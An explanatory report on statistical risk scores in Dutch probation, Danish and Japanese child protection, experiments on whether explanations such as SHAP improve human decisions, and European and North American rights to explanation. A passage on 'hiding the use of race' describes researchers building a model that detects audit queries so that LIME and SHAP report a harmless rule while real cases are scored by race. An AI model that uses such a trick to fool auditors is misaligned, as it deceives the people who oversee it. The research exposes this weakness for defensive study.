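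The software prompted officers for their final judgment immediately after showing the OxRec score. Their judgments matched the tool's category in 78% of cases. This doesn't show how often the score persuaded them, because they may have reached the same view anyway. But some of the five officers the inspectors interviewed said OxRec counted as much as their own assessment and could settle a doubtful case. Officers could depart from OxRec if they gave reasons.

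The courts were even less likely to find the fault. According to the government's Algorithm Register entry *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)*, the results went into an appendix to the advisory report, which the defendant, prosecutor and judge all received. The inspectors found 97 published rulings that mentioned an OxRec estimate. All concerned the risk of any reoffending, where the errors were larger. Most gave only the category, which cannot be checked precisely against the formula.

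Officers also used three points-based tools for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences. The software for these tools showed the points for each answer but no percentages, and the inspectors found no errors in the calculations. "High" on one of the tools, STATIC-99R, starts at a 19.6% chance of reoffending, while OxRec calls anything under 30% low for general reoffending. An officer who moves between the two could easily misread "high".

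### What would have exposed the Dutch faults

| Fault | How someone could have found it |
|---|---|
| Swapped formulas | Work out one score by hand, or compare predictions with outcomes in each group |
| Six-month rule | Read the code; the swap hid its effect on scores |
| Wrong drug weight | Compare the software's weight with the published one |
| Severe mental illness left out | Look for it among the questions |

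Showing reasons beside the score would not have exposed the swap. Both formulas use the same weights, so a list of the facts that raised or lowered a score would have looked much the same with either one. An officer would have seen a correct statement that youth and drug misuse had raised the risk, next to a percentage that was wrong by 12 points. Reasons would have been more useful for catching the omission of mental illness, since an officer with a psychotic client might have looked for the diagnosis in the list.

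Checking how well the tool ranked people would also have missed the swap, because the wrong formula kept non-prisoners in the same order and so left their AUC unchanged. To find the problem, somebody would have had to check calibration (whether predicted risks matched actual outcomes) separately for prisoners and non-prisoners. The first two-year outcomes were available by about 2020, but the inspectors found that the probation service had no plan for regular checks and that nobody there had overall responsibility for maintaining its algorithms.

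An even easier check was to count the "high" labels. Fazel and colleagues had reported that very few non-prisoners had a predicted two-year risk of any reoffending above 50%. With the formulas swapped, many more non-prisoners would have exceeded 50%, so an office that kept count might have become suspicious within months.

The inspectors found the errors by comparing the code and design documents with the published formula, and they needed that formula to identify the wrong drug weight. They used the service's record of software versions to date the errors to 2018. A defence lawyer with the percentages, the thirteen answers and the two scientific papers could in principle have found the swap too, which Eric Loomis's lawyer could not have done with COMPAS. But lawyers had little reason to suspect that a government office had copied a formula incorrectly, and nobody became responsible for checking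 just because the formula was published.

### Neighbourhood and income

Gijs van Dijck, a Dutch law professor, had warned the probation service in 2020 that OxRec could lead to ethnic profiling, because it scores the neighbourhood a person lives in and some neighbourhoods have many residents with a migration background. His warning was not about the software. The probation service replied that OxRec did not ask about ethnicity, and the minister said that the neighbourhood score selected people by socio-economic status.

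Neither reply answers the objection that the neighbourhood score could stand in for ethnicity without anyone asking about ethnicity. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights treats both neighbourhood and income as likely stand-ins for race or nationality. It allows profiling tools to use them only under strict conditions. For example, the user must show that these factors make the tool substantially better and that no reasonable alternative exists. The inspectors found that the probation service had never tested OxRec without them.

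The probation service's main defence was that the neighbourhood score changes the result by only 0–2% on average. The inspectors argued from the same figure that an input with so little effect probably does not improve the predictions enough to justify the risk of discrimination. Their argument is stronger for neighbourhood than for income, because nobody has measured the effect of income. The average also hides larger differences. In the Swedish data, each step on a ten-step scale of deprivation raised the rate of reoffending by about 3%, which adds up to about 30% between the least and most deprived areas.

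Jessica Westerik, the director of the largest probation organisation, said there had been enough scientific evidence that both inputs were relevant, according to DutchNews.nl's *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026). In Coenradie and Van Bruggen (2026), *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21)*, a set of written parliamentary questions and answers, the state secretary for justice agreed that ignoring such factors could make predictions less realistic. The government will remove the inputs only if it finds that they cause unjustified discrimination.

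The probation service could settle the factual part of this dispute. It could refit the tool without the two inputs and measure how much accuracy is lost. It could also check whether people with a migration background reoffend as often as their scores predict. If they reoffend less often, the tool is overstating their risk. Even if the predictions match, people could still disagree about whether a court should hear that a defendant is riskier because of where they live.

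### The pause

The inspectors told the probation organisations their first findings in July 2025. The organisations corrected the swap that autumn but kept using OxRec until 12 February 2026, the day the report came out. At the usual rate, officers would have produced about 25,000 more scores in those seven months, and the earliest would still have contained the swap, which managers already knew about. In Struijs and Van Bruggen (2026), *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS)*, the state secretary said that the organisations needed time to agree on new ways of working and that an earlier pause would have been irresponsible. That may justify delaying the pause, but the organisations could still have warned judges that the scores were unreliable.

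Officers now assess the risk of reoffending without OxRec, and colleagues check their work. The justice ministry intends to bring OxRec back after a full check of the software and an investigation of possible discrimination, according to its letter to parliament, the Directoraat-Generaal Straffen en Beschermen's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026). In the letter, the ministry says the organisations have repaired the swap, but not whether they have also repaired the six-month rule. According to the Algorithm Register in August 2026, OxRec was "in development" and researchers were repeating the Dutch validation.

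Nobody knows whether the wrong scores changed any sentences. Westerik could not rule out that people had left prison too early or received longer sentences, but thought it very unlikely. The state secretary told parliament that the government knew of no one who had demonstrably received a harsher punishment because of the scores. This is weak reassurance, because the government had also said it could not find out, as each report rested on a human judgment that nobody could reconstruct.

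That is true of the judgment, but the probation service could recalculate every score if it has kept the officers' answers, and count how many real people had the wrong label. It could then compare officers' judgments in cases where the label was wrong with their judgments in similar cases where it was right, much as researchers did in Allegheny County. This would show whether officers tended to follow the errors, though not which sentences were wrong. The service could also tell people that a court had received a wrong score about them.

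### Denmark: older children, higher scores

In Denmark, university researchers Therese Moreau Hansen, Roberta Sinatra and Vedran Sekara audited Decision Support, a child-protection algorithm designed to help municipal caseworkers judge how worrying a report is. In their 2024 paper, *Failing Our Youngest*, they found that the algorithm gave older children higher scores than younger ones even when every other recorded fact was the same.

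If a tool predicts placement in care, and municipalities place more teenagers than toddlers, a calibrated score will rise with age. But a toddler is easier to injure seriously and less able to tell anyone. A caseworker who takes the score as a measure of danger could therefore give the least attention to the children who most need protection. In Allegheny County, by contrast, a tool built for similar work generally gives younger alleged victims higher scores.

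Comparing the predictions with outcomes might not have exposed this problem, because if the predicted outcome is more common among teenagers, the tool could pass the test and still be misleading about babies. Listing reasons beside the score would have helped much more here than in the Dutch case. A caseworker with a report about an eight-month-old would have seen age listed as lowering the risk, and could have objected. Even without reasons, anyone with access to the tool could have entered the same invented case at ages 1, 8 and 15 and seen the score change.

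Moreau Hansen and colleagues also reported inconsistent scores and information leakage, which happens when a model learns from information it should not have. Leakage makes a tool look more accurate in testing than it will be in use, as the split siblings did with the first Allegheny tool. A caseworker could not have found leakage from any single score, even if the score came with reasons. The researchers advised against using algorithms of this kind in child protection.

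### Mie prefecture: what 39% meant

In early 2022, a nursery in Mie prefecture in Japan reported bruises on a small girl. The prefecture's child guidance office entered the case into an AI tool trained on its past records, and the tool showed 39%. The office did not take her into temporary custody. She died in May 2023, aged four, and police arrested her mother.

Japanese newspapers featured the figure prominently, but it does not show that the tool caused the decision. Prefectural officials said the number was only one consideration. Staff also reportedly went many months without seeing the girl after the decision, and a score based on a report in early 2022 could not have reflected what was happening at home a year later.

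The 39% estimated how likely a case like this was to lead to temporary custody, not how likely the girl was to be seriously hurt, so it did not mean that she was 61% likely to be safe. If the tool was calibrated, officials had taken children into custody in about 39 of every 100 similar cases. The office was deciding whether to take a child into custody with an estimate based on its own past decisions.

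An official needs to know the average to tell whether 39% is high, even though a percentage seems self-explanatory. This girl's score was three times the average if the office took 13% of reported children into custody, but below average if it took 50%.

The office also needed to decide how high a score justified custody. That depends on how bad it is to leave an endangered child at home compared with removing a safe one. If it is k times as bad, custody makes sense when the chance that the child needs protection is above 1/(1 + k), so with k = 3 the cut-off is 25%. Many people would want at least a 50% chance, but that is right only if k is no more than 1. Suppose, generously, that 39% was the chance that the girl needed protection. Custody then makes sense if k is more than about 1.6, and most people would surely put it higher than that for a child at risk of serious injury.

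One case cannot show that a score was wrong, whether it is this child's death after a 39% or another child staying home after a 14%. To test the tool, the prefecture would have to follow all the children with scores near 39% and count how many came to harm. Reasons given with the score might still have helped the office by showing whether the formula had taken account of where the bruises were.

### Japan's national tool

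The Japanese government was meanwhile developing a tool for child guidance offices across the country, at a cost of about ¥1 billion. Staff would answer 91 questions about a child, and the tool would score the child's need for temporary custody from 0 to 100. Its developers trained it on about 5,000 records of past cases.

The *Yomiuri Shimbun*, a national newspaper, reported in March 2025 that the Children and Families Agency had shelved the tool after a test. The agency ran 100 past cases through it and had senior staff at child guidance offices review the scores. The staff judged 62 of the scores wrong, often because they were far too low. In one case, the tool gave a score of 2 or 3 to a child who had described a savage beating by the mother. The tool's questions recorded whether a child had an injury but little about how bad it was.

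The error rate of about 60% therefore measures how often experienced officials disagreed with the scores. Nobody compared the scores with what later happened to the children. An obvious weakness of this kind of test is that it counts the tool as wrong even when the tool is right and the officials are mistaken. The test would also have been more convincing if the staff had rated each case before seeing its score. But 2 out of 100 is clearly the wrong score for a child who has been beaten like that, even without two years of outcomes to check it against. The agency found the problem before any office relied on the tool.

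The same test would probably have missed the Dutch swap, because experienced officials can spot an absurd score like 2 but not a 44 that should be a 55. Finding the error would have required a calculator, the published formula and the answers from one completed form.

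## Experiments that add explanations to a score

None of the child-protection trials compared scores with and without reasons. Most of the evidence on this comes from hotline workers who tried new screens and from online volunteers who predicted whether real defendants would reoffend. The workers wanted reasons and said the reasons helped. The volunteers who saw reasons mostly predicted no better than those who saw only the score.

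### What hotline workers asked for

Zytek and colleagues worked with 19 social workers and supervisors in Colorado to design Sibyl, a set of screens that explain a risk score. They drew up five kinds of explanation and asked the workers about each.

| Screen | What it showed | What workers thought |
|---|---|---|
| Factor contributions | How much each fact raised or lowered this child's score | The most useful |
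| Sandbox | The new score if up to four facts were different | Better for reviewing cases afterwards; people might mistake it for advice |
| Similar cases | What happened to past children with similar records | Likely to bias decisions, so the designers dropped it |
| Factor importance | Which facts matter most across all children | Too much to read during a case, but useful in training |
| Factor distributions | What past children with a given score were like, and how many went into care | Also better for training |

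Thirteen screeners then used Sibyl on real callers' accounts paired with artificial family records. They called the factor contributions helpful in 91.8% of their 73 case analyses, the factor distributions in 20.5%, the sandbox in 16.4% and factor importance in none. The list of contributions suited the teams' existing practice of setting out a family's risks and strengths side by side.

That preference is a little worrying, because the distributions screen showed what share of children with a given score went into care, and an official needs that figure more than any list of reasons. The workers may have missed it among the charts.

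The designers had to change the wording of the explanations. Statisticians call a factor that raises the score a "positive contribution", but social workers see a rising risk score as bad news, so the designers wrote "risk factors" and "protective factors" instead. Participants struggled with facts marked true or false, so the final version says "child does not have siblings" rather than "child has siblings: false". The formula also treated a child's exact age and several age bands as separate facts, so one could show a large effect and another none. The designers added these effects together, and cut the list from over 400 facts to the ten that affected the score most.

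Better wording could not fix every problem. One participant noticed that missing birth dates for two parents lowered the score, "which I can't imagine is protective." The list may have described the formula correctly, but "protective" suggests that something keeps a child safe, while the missing dates may only mean that the agency never had reason to record the parents' details.

Nobody knows whether Sibyl improved decisions. The artificial records had no real outcomes to check the decisions against, and every screener saw explanations, so there was no comparison group. The screeners' trust in the score is weak evidence of improvement, because the reason they gave most often for trusting it was that it matched their own judgment.

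Workers in Allegheny County also wanted to see the tool's weights, but they were at least as interested in the information it lacked. Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Why Do I Care What's Similar?*, discussed ten designs for a new screen with 12 screeners and supervisors, though not everyone saw every design. One design would let workers add or remove facts and get a new score, and all eight people who saw it liked it. One supervisor wanted to allow for a father who had gone to jail ten years earlier and had since turned his life around. Workers suggested showing supervisors both the original and the edited score, with a written justification for the change. These are sensible safeguards, but the developers tested the tool on unedited records, so nobody knows how often children with an edited score of 9 go into care.

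Six of eight workers expected to benefit from a list of what the tool had and had not considered, but the list alone was not enough. A worker who saw the line "mother's fourth referral" wanted to know what the referrals were about, because four calls about one incident, or from a feuding relative, mean less than four separate injuries.

The workers were less sure about statistics. One misread a curve of possible scores as showing how many past reports investigators had confirmed. They preferred a warning that a case was unusual, especially if it pointed to missing data. One screener remembered a child with serious behavioural problems and a low score, whose treatment records were in another county. Six of nine thought it would help to see similar past cases, but one supervisor objected that a neighbour's case had nothing to do with this one, an objection that would count against any risk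 score.

All of this is opinion about sketches. The workers said which designs they expected to help, and made no decisions with them.

### How to compute a contribution

For a tool that adds up points, the contribution of each fact is easy to work out:

contribution = weight × (this family's value − the baseline value)

The baseline is usually the average family. Here is an invented tool that uses three facts, applied to a family with a baby, two recent reports and no parent in jail.

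| Fact | Weight | This family | Average family | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier reports in the past year | 2 | 2 | 3 | −2.0 |
| Child under one year old | 3 | 1 | 0.1 | +2.7 |
| Parent in jail in the past year | 2 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| Total points | | 7.0 | 6.7 | +0.3 |

An average of 0.1 means that one family in ten has a baby. The contributions add up to the whole difference between this family's 7 points and the average of 6.7. Unlike the total, the list also shows that this family is close to average only because its few reports offset the child's age.

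The contributions show exactly how many points each factor adds, but not how much it adds to the probability, which depends on the family's other points. On the curve from the report's first invented scale, three points for a baby raise the risk by about 10 percentage points for a family with 4 other points, and by about 29 for a family with 8. A worker who sees "child under one: +3" on a screen therefore can't work out from that alone how much more likely placement is.

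### LIME and SHAP

A random forest has no single list of weights, so software has to estimate how much each input contributes to the score by trying out different inputs. Two methods are common.

LIME makes many altered copies of a case, gets the model's score for each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, counting the copies closest to the original most. The weights in that sum are the explanation. They may describe the model well for similar cases but badly for others.

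SHAP uses a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff. It starts from the average prediction, adds the facts of the case one at a time, and records how much the prediction changes at each step. Because these changes depend on the order, it averages them over all possible orders. Suppose the average risk is 10%. Knowing only that there is a baby raises it to 14%, knowing only that a parent is in jail raises it to 12%, and knowing both raises it to 30%.

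| Order | Baby adds | Jail adds |
|---|---|---|
| Baby first, then jail | 4 points | 16 points |
| Jail first, then baby | 18 points | 2 points |
| Average (the SHAP value) | 11 points | 9 points |

The two values add up to the full 20-point rise. Twenty facts can be put in over two quintillion orders, so the software usually takes shortcuts or estimates the average from a sample. For a simple sum of points, SHAP gives the same contributions as the table for the family with the baby. Sibyl used SHAP for the Colorado tool.

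### Do people predict better with reasons?

Green and Chen, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, tested this with 1,156 online workers in March 2019. Each read short profiles of 40 real defendants and estimated the chance that each would miss court or be arrested before trial. The participants earned more for better predictions:

prediction score = 1 − (prediction − outcome)²

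The outcome is 1 if the defendant broke the terms of release and 0 if not. Someone who predicted a 30% chance of a violation would score 0.91 if the defendant complied and 0.51 if not.

| What participants saw | Average prediction score |
|---|---|
| Profile only | 0.750 |
| Profile and risk score | 0.774 |
| The same, but after making their own prediction first | 0.782 |
| The same, plus the true outcome after each prediction | 0.751 |
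| (The tool's own predictions) | 0.803 |

Another 174 participants saw the risk score with a list of the facts that had pushed it up or down. Green and Chen hoped this would stop people from double-counting facts the tool had already used. The list made no significant difference to participants' predictions.

Making a prediction before seeing the score did help slightly. This gives some support to the order that Douglas County chose, though the participants were volunteers working alone, not teams. Learning the outcomes made people's predictions worse. After seeing that each defendant either had or had not got into trouble, many began to answer close to 0% or 100%.

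In *Do Explanations Improve the Quality of AI-assisted Human Decisions?* (2023), Ibrahim, Ghassemi and Alhanai repeated the test with better explanations, using 559 participants and the Broward County data. Some participants saw SHAP lists, and others saw counterfactuals, which describe a change to the defendant that would reverse the result, such as having two earlier convictions instead of seven. The table shows how much of the gap between unaided people and the tool each group closed.

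| What participants saw with the profile | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Risk score only | 56% |
| Score and full SHAP list | 54% |
| Score and the top SHAP fact in each direction | 47% |
| Score and varied counterfactuals | 45% |
| Score and counterfactuals limited to age, convictions and charge level | 38% |

None of the explanations significantly improved on the bare score, and all four groups did slightly worse than it. Participants rated most of the explanations at least moderately useful, but those who found them more useful did not predict any better.

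*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, 2020) describes a third experiment, which used a different kind of explanation, a short rule stating which facts were enough to fix the prediction whatever the others were. In the experiment, 150 people each judged 50 Broward defendants. A third of the people had no AI, a third saw a prediction that was right about 69% of the time, and a third saw the prediction and its rule. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, and people with no help were right 63.7% of the time. With only 50 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a benefit of two or three percentage points, but it would have detected a large one.

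### Trust, agreement and spotting a wrong score

People can trust a tool more, or follow it more often, without making better decisions. Suppose a tool is right in 70 of 100 cases. A judge who always follows it is also right in 70 and catches none of its 30 mistakes. A second judge follows 60 of the right predictions and 20 of the wrong ones. This judge agrees with the tool in only 80 cases but is also right in 70 (the 60 plus the 10 mistakes caught). The two judges are equally accurate, but only the second is useful as a check on the tool.

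Several experiments suggest that explanations make people agree with an AI more often, whether or not it is right. A list of plausible facts can make even a wrong score look reasonable. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of this research, describes a study by Gagan Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people's decisions worse when the AI was wrong. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, by Chen, Liao and colleagues, also notes that explanations have not helped consistently and can lead people to rely too much on a mistaken system.

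The reoffending experiments had less clear results. In Alufaisan and colleagues' experiment, participants followed correct predictions more often than wrong ones, but seeing the rules did not change how often they followed either. Green and Chen found that people relied on the pretrial tool less when its predictions were better, whether they saw explanations or only the score. For predictions about loan defaults, only the group with explanations relied on the tool more when it was more accurate.

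Two results are more encouraging. When Ibrahim and colleagues separately analysed the cases in which the tool was wrong, participants with varied counterfactuals did better than those with the bare score. However, the study tested four kinds of explanation, so even if none worked, there was almost a one-in-five chance that at least one would look significant. Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, had 782 people predict reoffending for 32 defendants, first alone and then after seeing a model's prediction. They checked whether explanations helped people to understand the model, notice when its predictions were uncertain, and trust it more when it was right. Lists of contributions met more of these aims than the other kinds of explanation did, and counterfactuals did not seem to help people trust the model more when it was right. When other participants predicted which trees grew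 in a forest, a subject they knew less about, many of the explanations met none of the aims.

In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) tested the Allegheny workers' favourite idea by letting participants change details about a defendant and see how the prediction changed. Participants found this more useful than a fixed explanation but were no more accurate. They were more likely to focus on age and race, less likely to identify the facts that predicted reoffending, and more often wrong when they disagreed with the tool. They may have used the controls to confirm what they already believed.

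People may be able to help when defendants are unlike those in the tool's training data. Liu and colleagues tested this in the same experiment, for example with young defendants when the tool had learned only from older ones. Participants were less likely to follow the tool's wrong predictions about these defendants, and sometimes slightly outperformed it.

In all these experiments, a prediction counted as wrong if it did not come true. The volunteers saw the same facts the tool had used, and often nothing in those facts could have revealed the error, even with an explanation. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argued in 2023 that explanations improve decisions mainly when they let people verify an answer, as a drawn route lets someone check the solution to a maze. A list of facts cannot verify that a man will be arrested next year, but it can reveal that the tool has counted the records of a father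 who has no contact with the child. Allegheny's workers encountered errors of that kind, but the volunteers had no chance to find any.

### Hiding the use of race

LIME and SHAP analyze a model by having it score altered copies of a case. Many of these copies are impossible or very unlikely, such as a 19-year-old with thirty earlier convictions. In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues showed how a dishonest developer could exploit this.

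Researchers used the COMPAS data from Broward County to build a deliberately racist model that rated defendants high-risk if they were Black and low-risk otherwise. They then trained a second model to tell real defendants from artificial copies. The combined system applied the racist rule to cases that looked real, and a harmless rule based on a meaningless invented fact to cases that looked like copies.

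Every real defendant therefore got a rating based on race, while the explanation software mostly received results from the harmless rule. LIME listed the meaningless fact as the main reason and left out race. SHAP was harder to fool, but it could also produce misleading lists.

An auditor who relied on the explanations would have passed this model. Comparing the ratings of Black and white defendants with similar records would have revealed the problem at once, even without the formula. Anyone with the formula could have read the racist rule directly. The trick is therefore dangerous mainly where a company keeps its formula secret and offers explanations instead.

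A misleading explanation can also persuade people who know the subject to trust a model. In 2020, Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani built a bail model that used race and gender, then wrote explanations that closely matched its predictions but mentioned only more acceptable facts related to race and gender. People with a background in law or criminal justice were far more willing to trust the model after seeing these explanations than after seeing ones that mentioned race and gender themselves.

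### Honest explanations that mislead

An explanation can mislead even when the developers are honest. LIME relies on a random sample of altered copies of a defendant's data, so two runs on the same defendant can list different factors. Even when a method calculates each factor's contribution to the score exactly, the results are easy to misread.

Explanations can mislead workers when the facts behind a score are correlated. If parents who have been to jail also tend to have many earlier reports, a fitting procedure such as LASSO may put most of the weight on jail and little or none on the reports. The explanation would then correctly show that the reports added little or nothing to the score. A worker could take the reports for new information and raise the estimate. The explanation would then have caused the double counting it was meant to prevent, because the weight on jail already reflects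 much of what the reports predict.

A large contribution to the score may also have no effect on the recommendation. On Virginia's drug worksheet, defendants who score 15 or less are recommended for an alternative sentence, and being under 21 adds 9 points. A 20-year-old with 30 points would still be above the cut-off without those 9 points. For a defendant with 16 points, the single point for an earlier jail term makes the difference. A judge who wants to know why a defendant wasn't recommended needs to know which facts would change that, and a ranking by points can put those facts at the bottom.

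Sibyl's designers noted that listing the reassuring facts first might lead to different decisions from listing the worrying facts first, because people give too much weight to whatever comes to mind most easily. They did not test this, but an agency could do so cheaply.

### Pooled results and newer designs

Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) found that some studies reported better decisions with explanations and others almost no effect, so they pooled the results. The broadest such analysis, by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024), combined 106 experiments on people working with AI in many fields. People with AI help did better than people alone, but on average worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks. Explanations from the AI made no significant difference.

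Vaccaro and her colleagues mostly compared experiments that used different tasks and tools, so they could have missed a modest benefit from explanations. But if explanations reliably made people much better at using a prediction, some sign of it should have appeared across the 106 experiments.

Newer work changes what explanations contain instead of asking whether they help. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025), which measured how much of an AI's useful information people take in, also tested a version of SHAP that highlights information the person is not already using. People who saw it reduced their errors more than people who saw ordinary SHAP values. The task did not involve courts or child protection, but the idea suits a screening team well. One Allegheny screener had made a similar request, to see only the unusual facts that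 had affected the score and not the ones workers always check.

In 2024, Alexandra Zytek, who led the work on Sibyl, and her colleagues built Explingo, which uses language models to turn a list of contributions into sentences and grades the sentences for accuracy, completeness, fluency and length. They did not test whether reading the sentences improved anyone's decisions. Plain sentences would remove the "true" and "false" labels that confused Sibyl's users. But a fluent paragraph may also be more persuasive than a bar chart when the score is wrong, so an agency should test it on wrong scores before giving it to officials.

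### From volunteers to officials

Online volunteers differ from officials in ways that could make explanations look better or worse than they are. The Sibyl study included 12 data and social scientists with no screening experience. They said they had used the score "a lot" or "a great deal" in 46.4% of cases, compared with 15.6% for the screeners. One of the scientists wrote that they had no idea what was going on in a case and had deferred to the model. An explanation that makes people follow a score too readily may therefore do less harm among experienced workers.

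Groups of volunteers can also differ from one another. In Green and Chen's experiment, participants tended to go above the tool's estimate for Black defendants and below it for white ones. Ibrahim and colleagues found the opposite, with participants lowering the scores of Black defendants more. Some said they expected algorithms to be racist and had adjusted for it. Because two groups from the same website differed in the direction of their bias, neither result is a safe guide to how judges will act.

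The more serious limitation is that the volunteers saw only the facts the tool had used, sometimes with race and gender as well. A hotline worker has also heard the caller, and a judge has seen the defendant. Explanations might help these officials by reminding them of something only they know, but an experiment cannot detect that benefit if its participants know nothing extra.

Volunteers and officials also have different incentives. A volunteer could earn a bonus of up to $2 for accurate predictions. An official who closes a report on a child who is later injured may face an inquiry, and might value a list of reasons because it helps to justify the decision. Several Allegheny workers wanted explanations partly for this purpose. That may be a good reason to provide explanations, but it is separate from whether they improve decisions.

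The volunteer experiments are good evidence against the claim that people will use a score better if they can see what went into it. They are much weaker evidence about experienced screeners with a full case file. An agency could test its own screeners without years of hospital records. It could take old reports with known outcomes, give the screeners the caller's account and the family file, and show half of them how much each factor contributed to each score. It could also plant errors, such as an unrelated man's jail record or an earlier stay in foster care recorded as a zero, and count how many each group caught.

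## What the law requires to be explained, and to whom

Even if reasons do little to help an official predict, a person who has been scored may need them to find a wrong entry, challenge a decision, or learn that a score played a part in it. Depending on the place and the kind of case, the law may let people find out that a score exists, check the facts behind it, learn how it was computed, get reasons for the decision, or have a human make the decision. The most detailed European rulings concern people who were refused credit. Defendants and parents often have weaker rights than bank customers.

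### Knowing that a score exists

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires organisations to tell people about decisions that a computer makes alone and that significantly affect them. A company could argue that this duty doesn't apply to it if it only computes a score and leaves someone else to act on it. The German credit agency SCHUFA made this argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a Court of Justice of the European Union case that lawyers usually call *SCHUFA*.

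A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but would not say which facts it had used or how it had weighted them. It said it only supplied information and lenders made the decisions. But banks refused nearly every applicant whose score was too low, so the court held that producing the score was the automated decision. Otherwise nobody would have had to explain the score, because SCHUFA could have said it made no decision and the lender had never seen the formula.

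Most of the scores that courts and child-protection agencies use would probably not meet this test, which requires that the recipient "draws strongly" on the score. Virginia's judges and Allegheny's supervisors, for example, often depart from what the tool recommends. A European office that did the same could argue that its officials make the decisions. Oddly, this means an office has to tell people more about its scores the more automatically it follows them. A family may have no right to be told about a score that decided an evenly balanced meeting, even though it mattered just as much to them.

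The GDPR does not apply when police, prosecutors and other authorities investigate crime or carry out sentences. A separate EU directive from 2016 covers that work and lets people ask for the data an authority holds on them, but it leaves out the GDPR's right to information about the logic of an automated decision. A defendant could use the directive to obtain a score without learning why it was high.

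The EU's 2024 AI Act will add a duty to tell people when a "high-risk" system helps to make a decision about them. People need to know that a score exists before they can ask to see the facts behind it, though knowing about it does not by itself correct any errors.

### Seeing the inputs

A Kansas judge put John Walls on probation and used a risk score to help set the terms. The score came from the Level of Service Inventory–Revised, a 54-item form that covers topics such as criminal record, work and drug use. Walls asked to see his assessment, but the judge gave him only a cover page that summarised the results. In *State v. Walls* (2017), the Kansas Court of Appeals held that this violated his right to due process, because he could not challenge information the judge had relied on. It ordered a new sentencing hearing.

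Seeing the answers was more useful to Walls than to Eric Loomis, who was not told how COMPAS weighted his. Each item on the Kansas form adds at most one point. If Walls had scored 30 and could prove three answers wrong, he would have known that the correct total was 27 and whether that put him in a lower band. When a tool simply adds up points, a right to see the inputs comes close to a full explanation of the score. The decision is unpublished, though, so other Kansas courts do not have to follow it.

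In the EU, people can already ask to see and correct the personal data behind a decision, whether or not the decision was fully automated. Canada's prison law similarly lets prisoners ask for a correction to their file, and if the prison service refuses, it must attach a note of the request. But if the software still uses the disputed entry, the score stays the same, and an official who sees it may never open the note.

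A right to check the inputs helps only with errors in those inputs, so it would not have exposed the Dutch probation service's swapped formulas.

### Learning how the score was computed

An Austrian woman, whom the court papers call CK, applied for a €10-a-month mobile phone contract. The phone company turned her down because an automated check by Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain facts about her equal weight. It also gave her a score showing very good credit, the opposite of what the phone company had been told.

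A court in Vienna appointed an expert to work out what the company should disclose. The expert wanted CK to have her data, the formula, the value she was given for each factor, and the ranges within which different answers got the same value. To let her check that the company was telling the truth, the expert also wanted it to list the scores it had produced by the same method in the six months before and after hers.

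In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), by contrast, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step counts as an explanation, because most people could not follow them. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person concerned how far different data about them would have changed the result.

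This is a right to an explanation of the score, and it could be the most useful kind for someone who disputes an entry. Glenn Rodríguez, the New York prisoner with a wrong answer on his COMPAS form, needed to know how correcting it would change his score and could not find out. Such counterfactuals did not make people better at predicting in the volunteer experiments, but predicting is a different task from correcting an error.

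The ruling doesn't say which changes a company has to test, so the company could report the effect of a higher income and leave out the effect of the disputed entry. The comparison also comes from the same software as the score, so if the formula is wrong, the explanation will be wrong too. The expert's list gave CK a better chance of catching such an error, though she would probably have needed her own expert to use it.

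The court was firmer about secrecy, holding that EU law does not allow a blanket rule like Austria's, which generally denied people access to information if disclosing it would reveal a trade secret. A company that claims information is a trade secret must give it to a court or data-protection authority, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. No judge in the Loomis case examined the COMPAS formula. Under the European procedure, a judge could at least have asked an expert to check it without making it public.

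Idaho's legislature went further in 2019, but only for tools that estimate risk before trial. Its statute lets anyone inspect, audit and test the records and data that developers used to build or validate such a tool. A defendant may also review all the calculations and data behind their own score. Developers and courts cannot use trade secrecy to block either request. The statute therefore covers explanations of both the tool and the score, and a defendant with a good lawyer could use it to find a false answer, a wrong weight or a swapped formula.

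Few defendants are likely to test the tool themselves. A bail hearing happens within days of an arrest, and many defendants cannot afford a statistician. Public defenders or researchers could test it on behalf of everyone it scores, which is probably how the statute can do the most good. An earlier version of the bill would also have required proof that a tool was free of bias. Legislators removed that requirement, so the state does not have to show that Idaho's tools are unbiased, though the public may check them for bias.

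### Evidence that the tool works

Canada's prison service assessed Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving life sentences, with five psychological and risk tools, including the sexual-offence tool Static-99. The tools' developers had tested them mostly on non-Indigenous people. Ewert argued that nobody had shown that they worked for Indigenous prisoners, a complaint that access to his own file could not have settled.

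In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada ruled seven to two that the prison service had broken a statute requiring it to take all reasonable steps to ensure that the information it uses about prisoners is accurate. The service argued that this duty covered facts in a file but not test results. The majority held that it covered both. The service had known about the concern since 2000 but kept using the tools without finding out whether the concern was justified.

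A tool can overstate the risk for Indigenous prisoners as a group even if every fact on their forms is true and every calculation is correct, and no prisoner could tell this from their own case. Detecting the error requires following the whole group and comparing the predictions with what happened, and the *Ewert* ruling makes that the job of the agency that uses the tool. The result, the tool's tested accuracy for a particular group, is part of an explanation of the tool.

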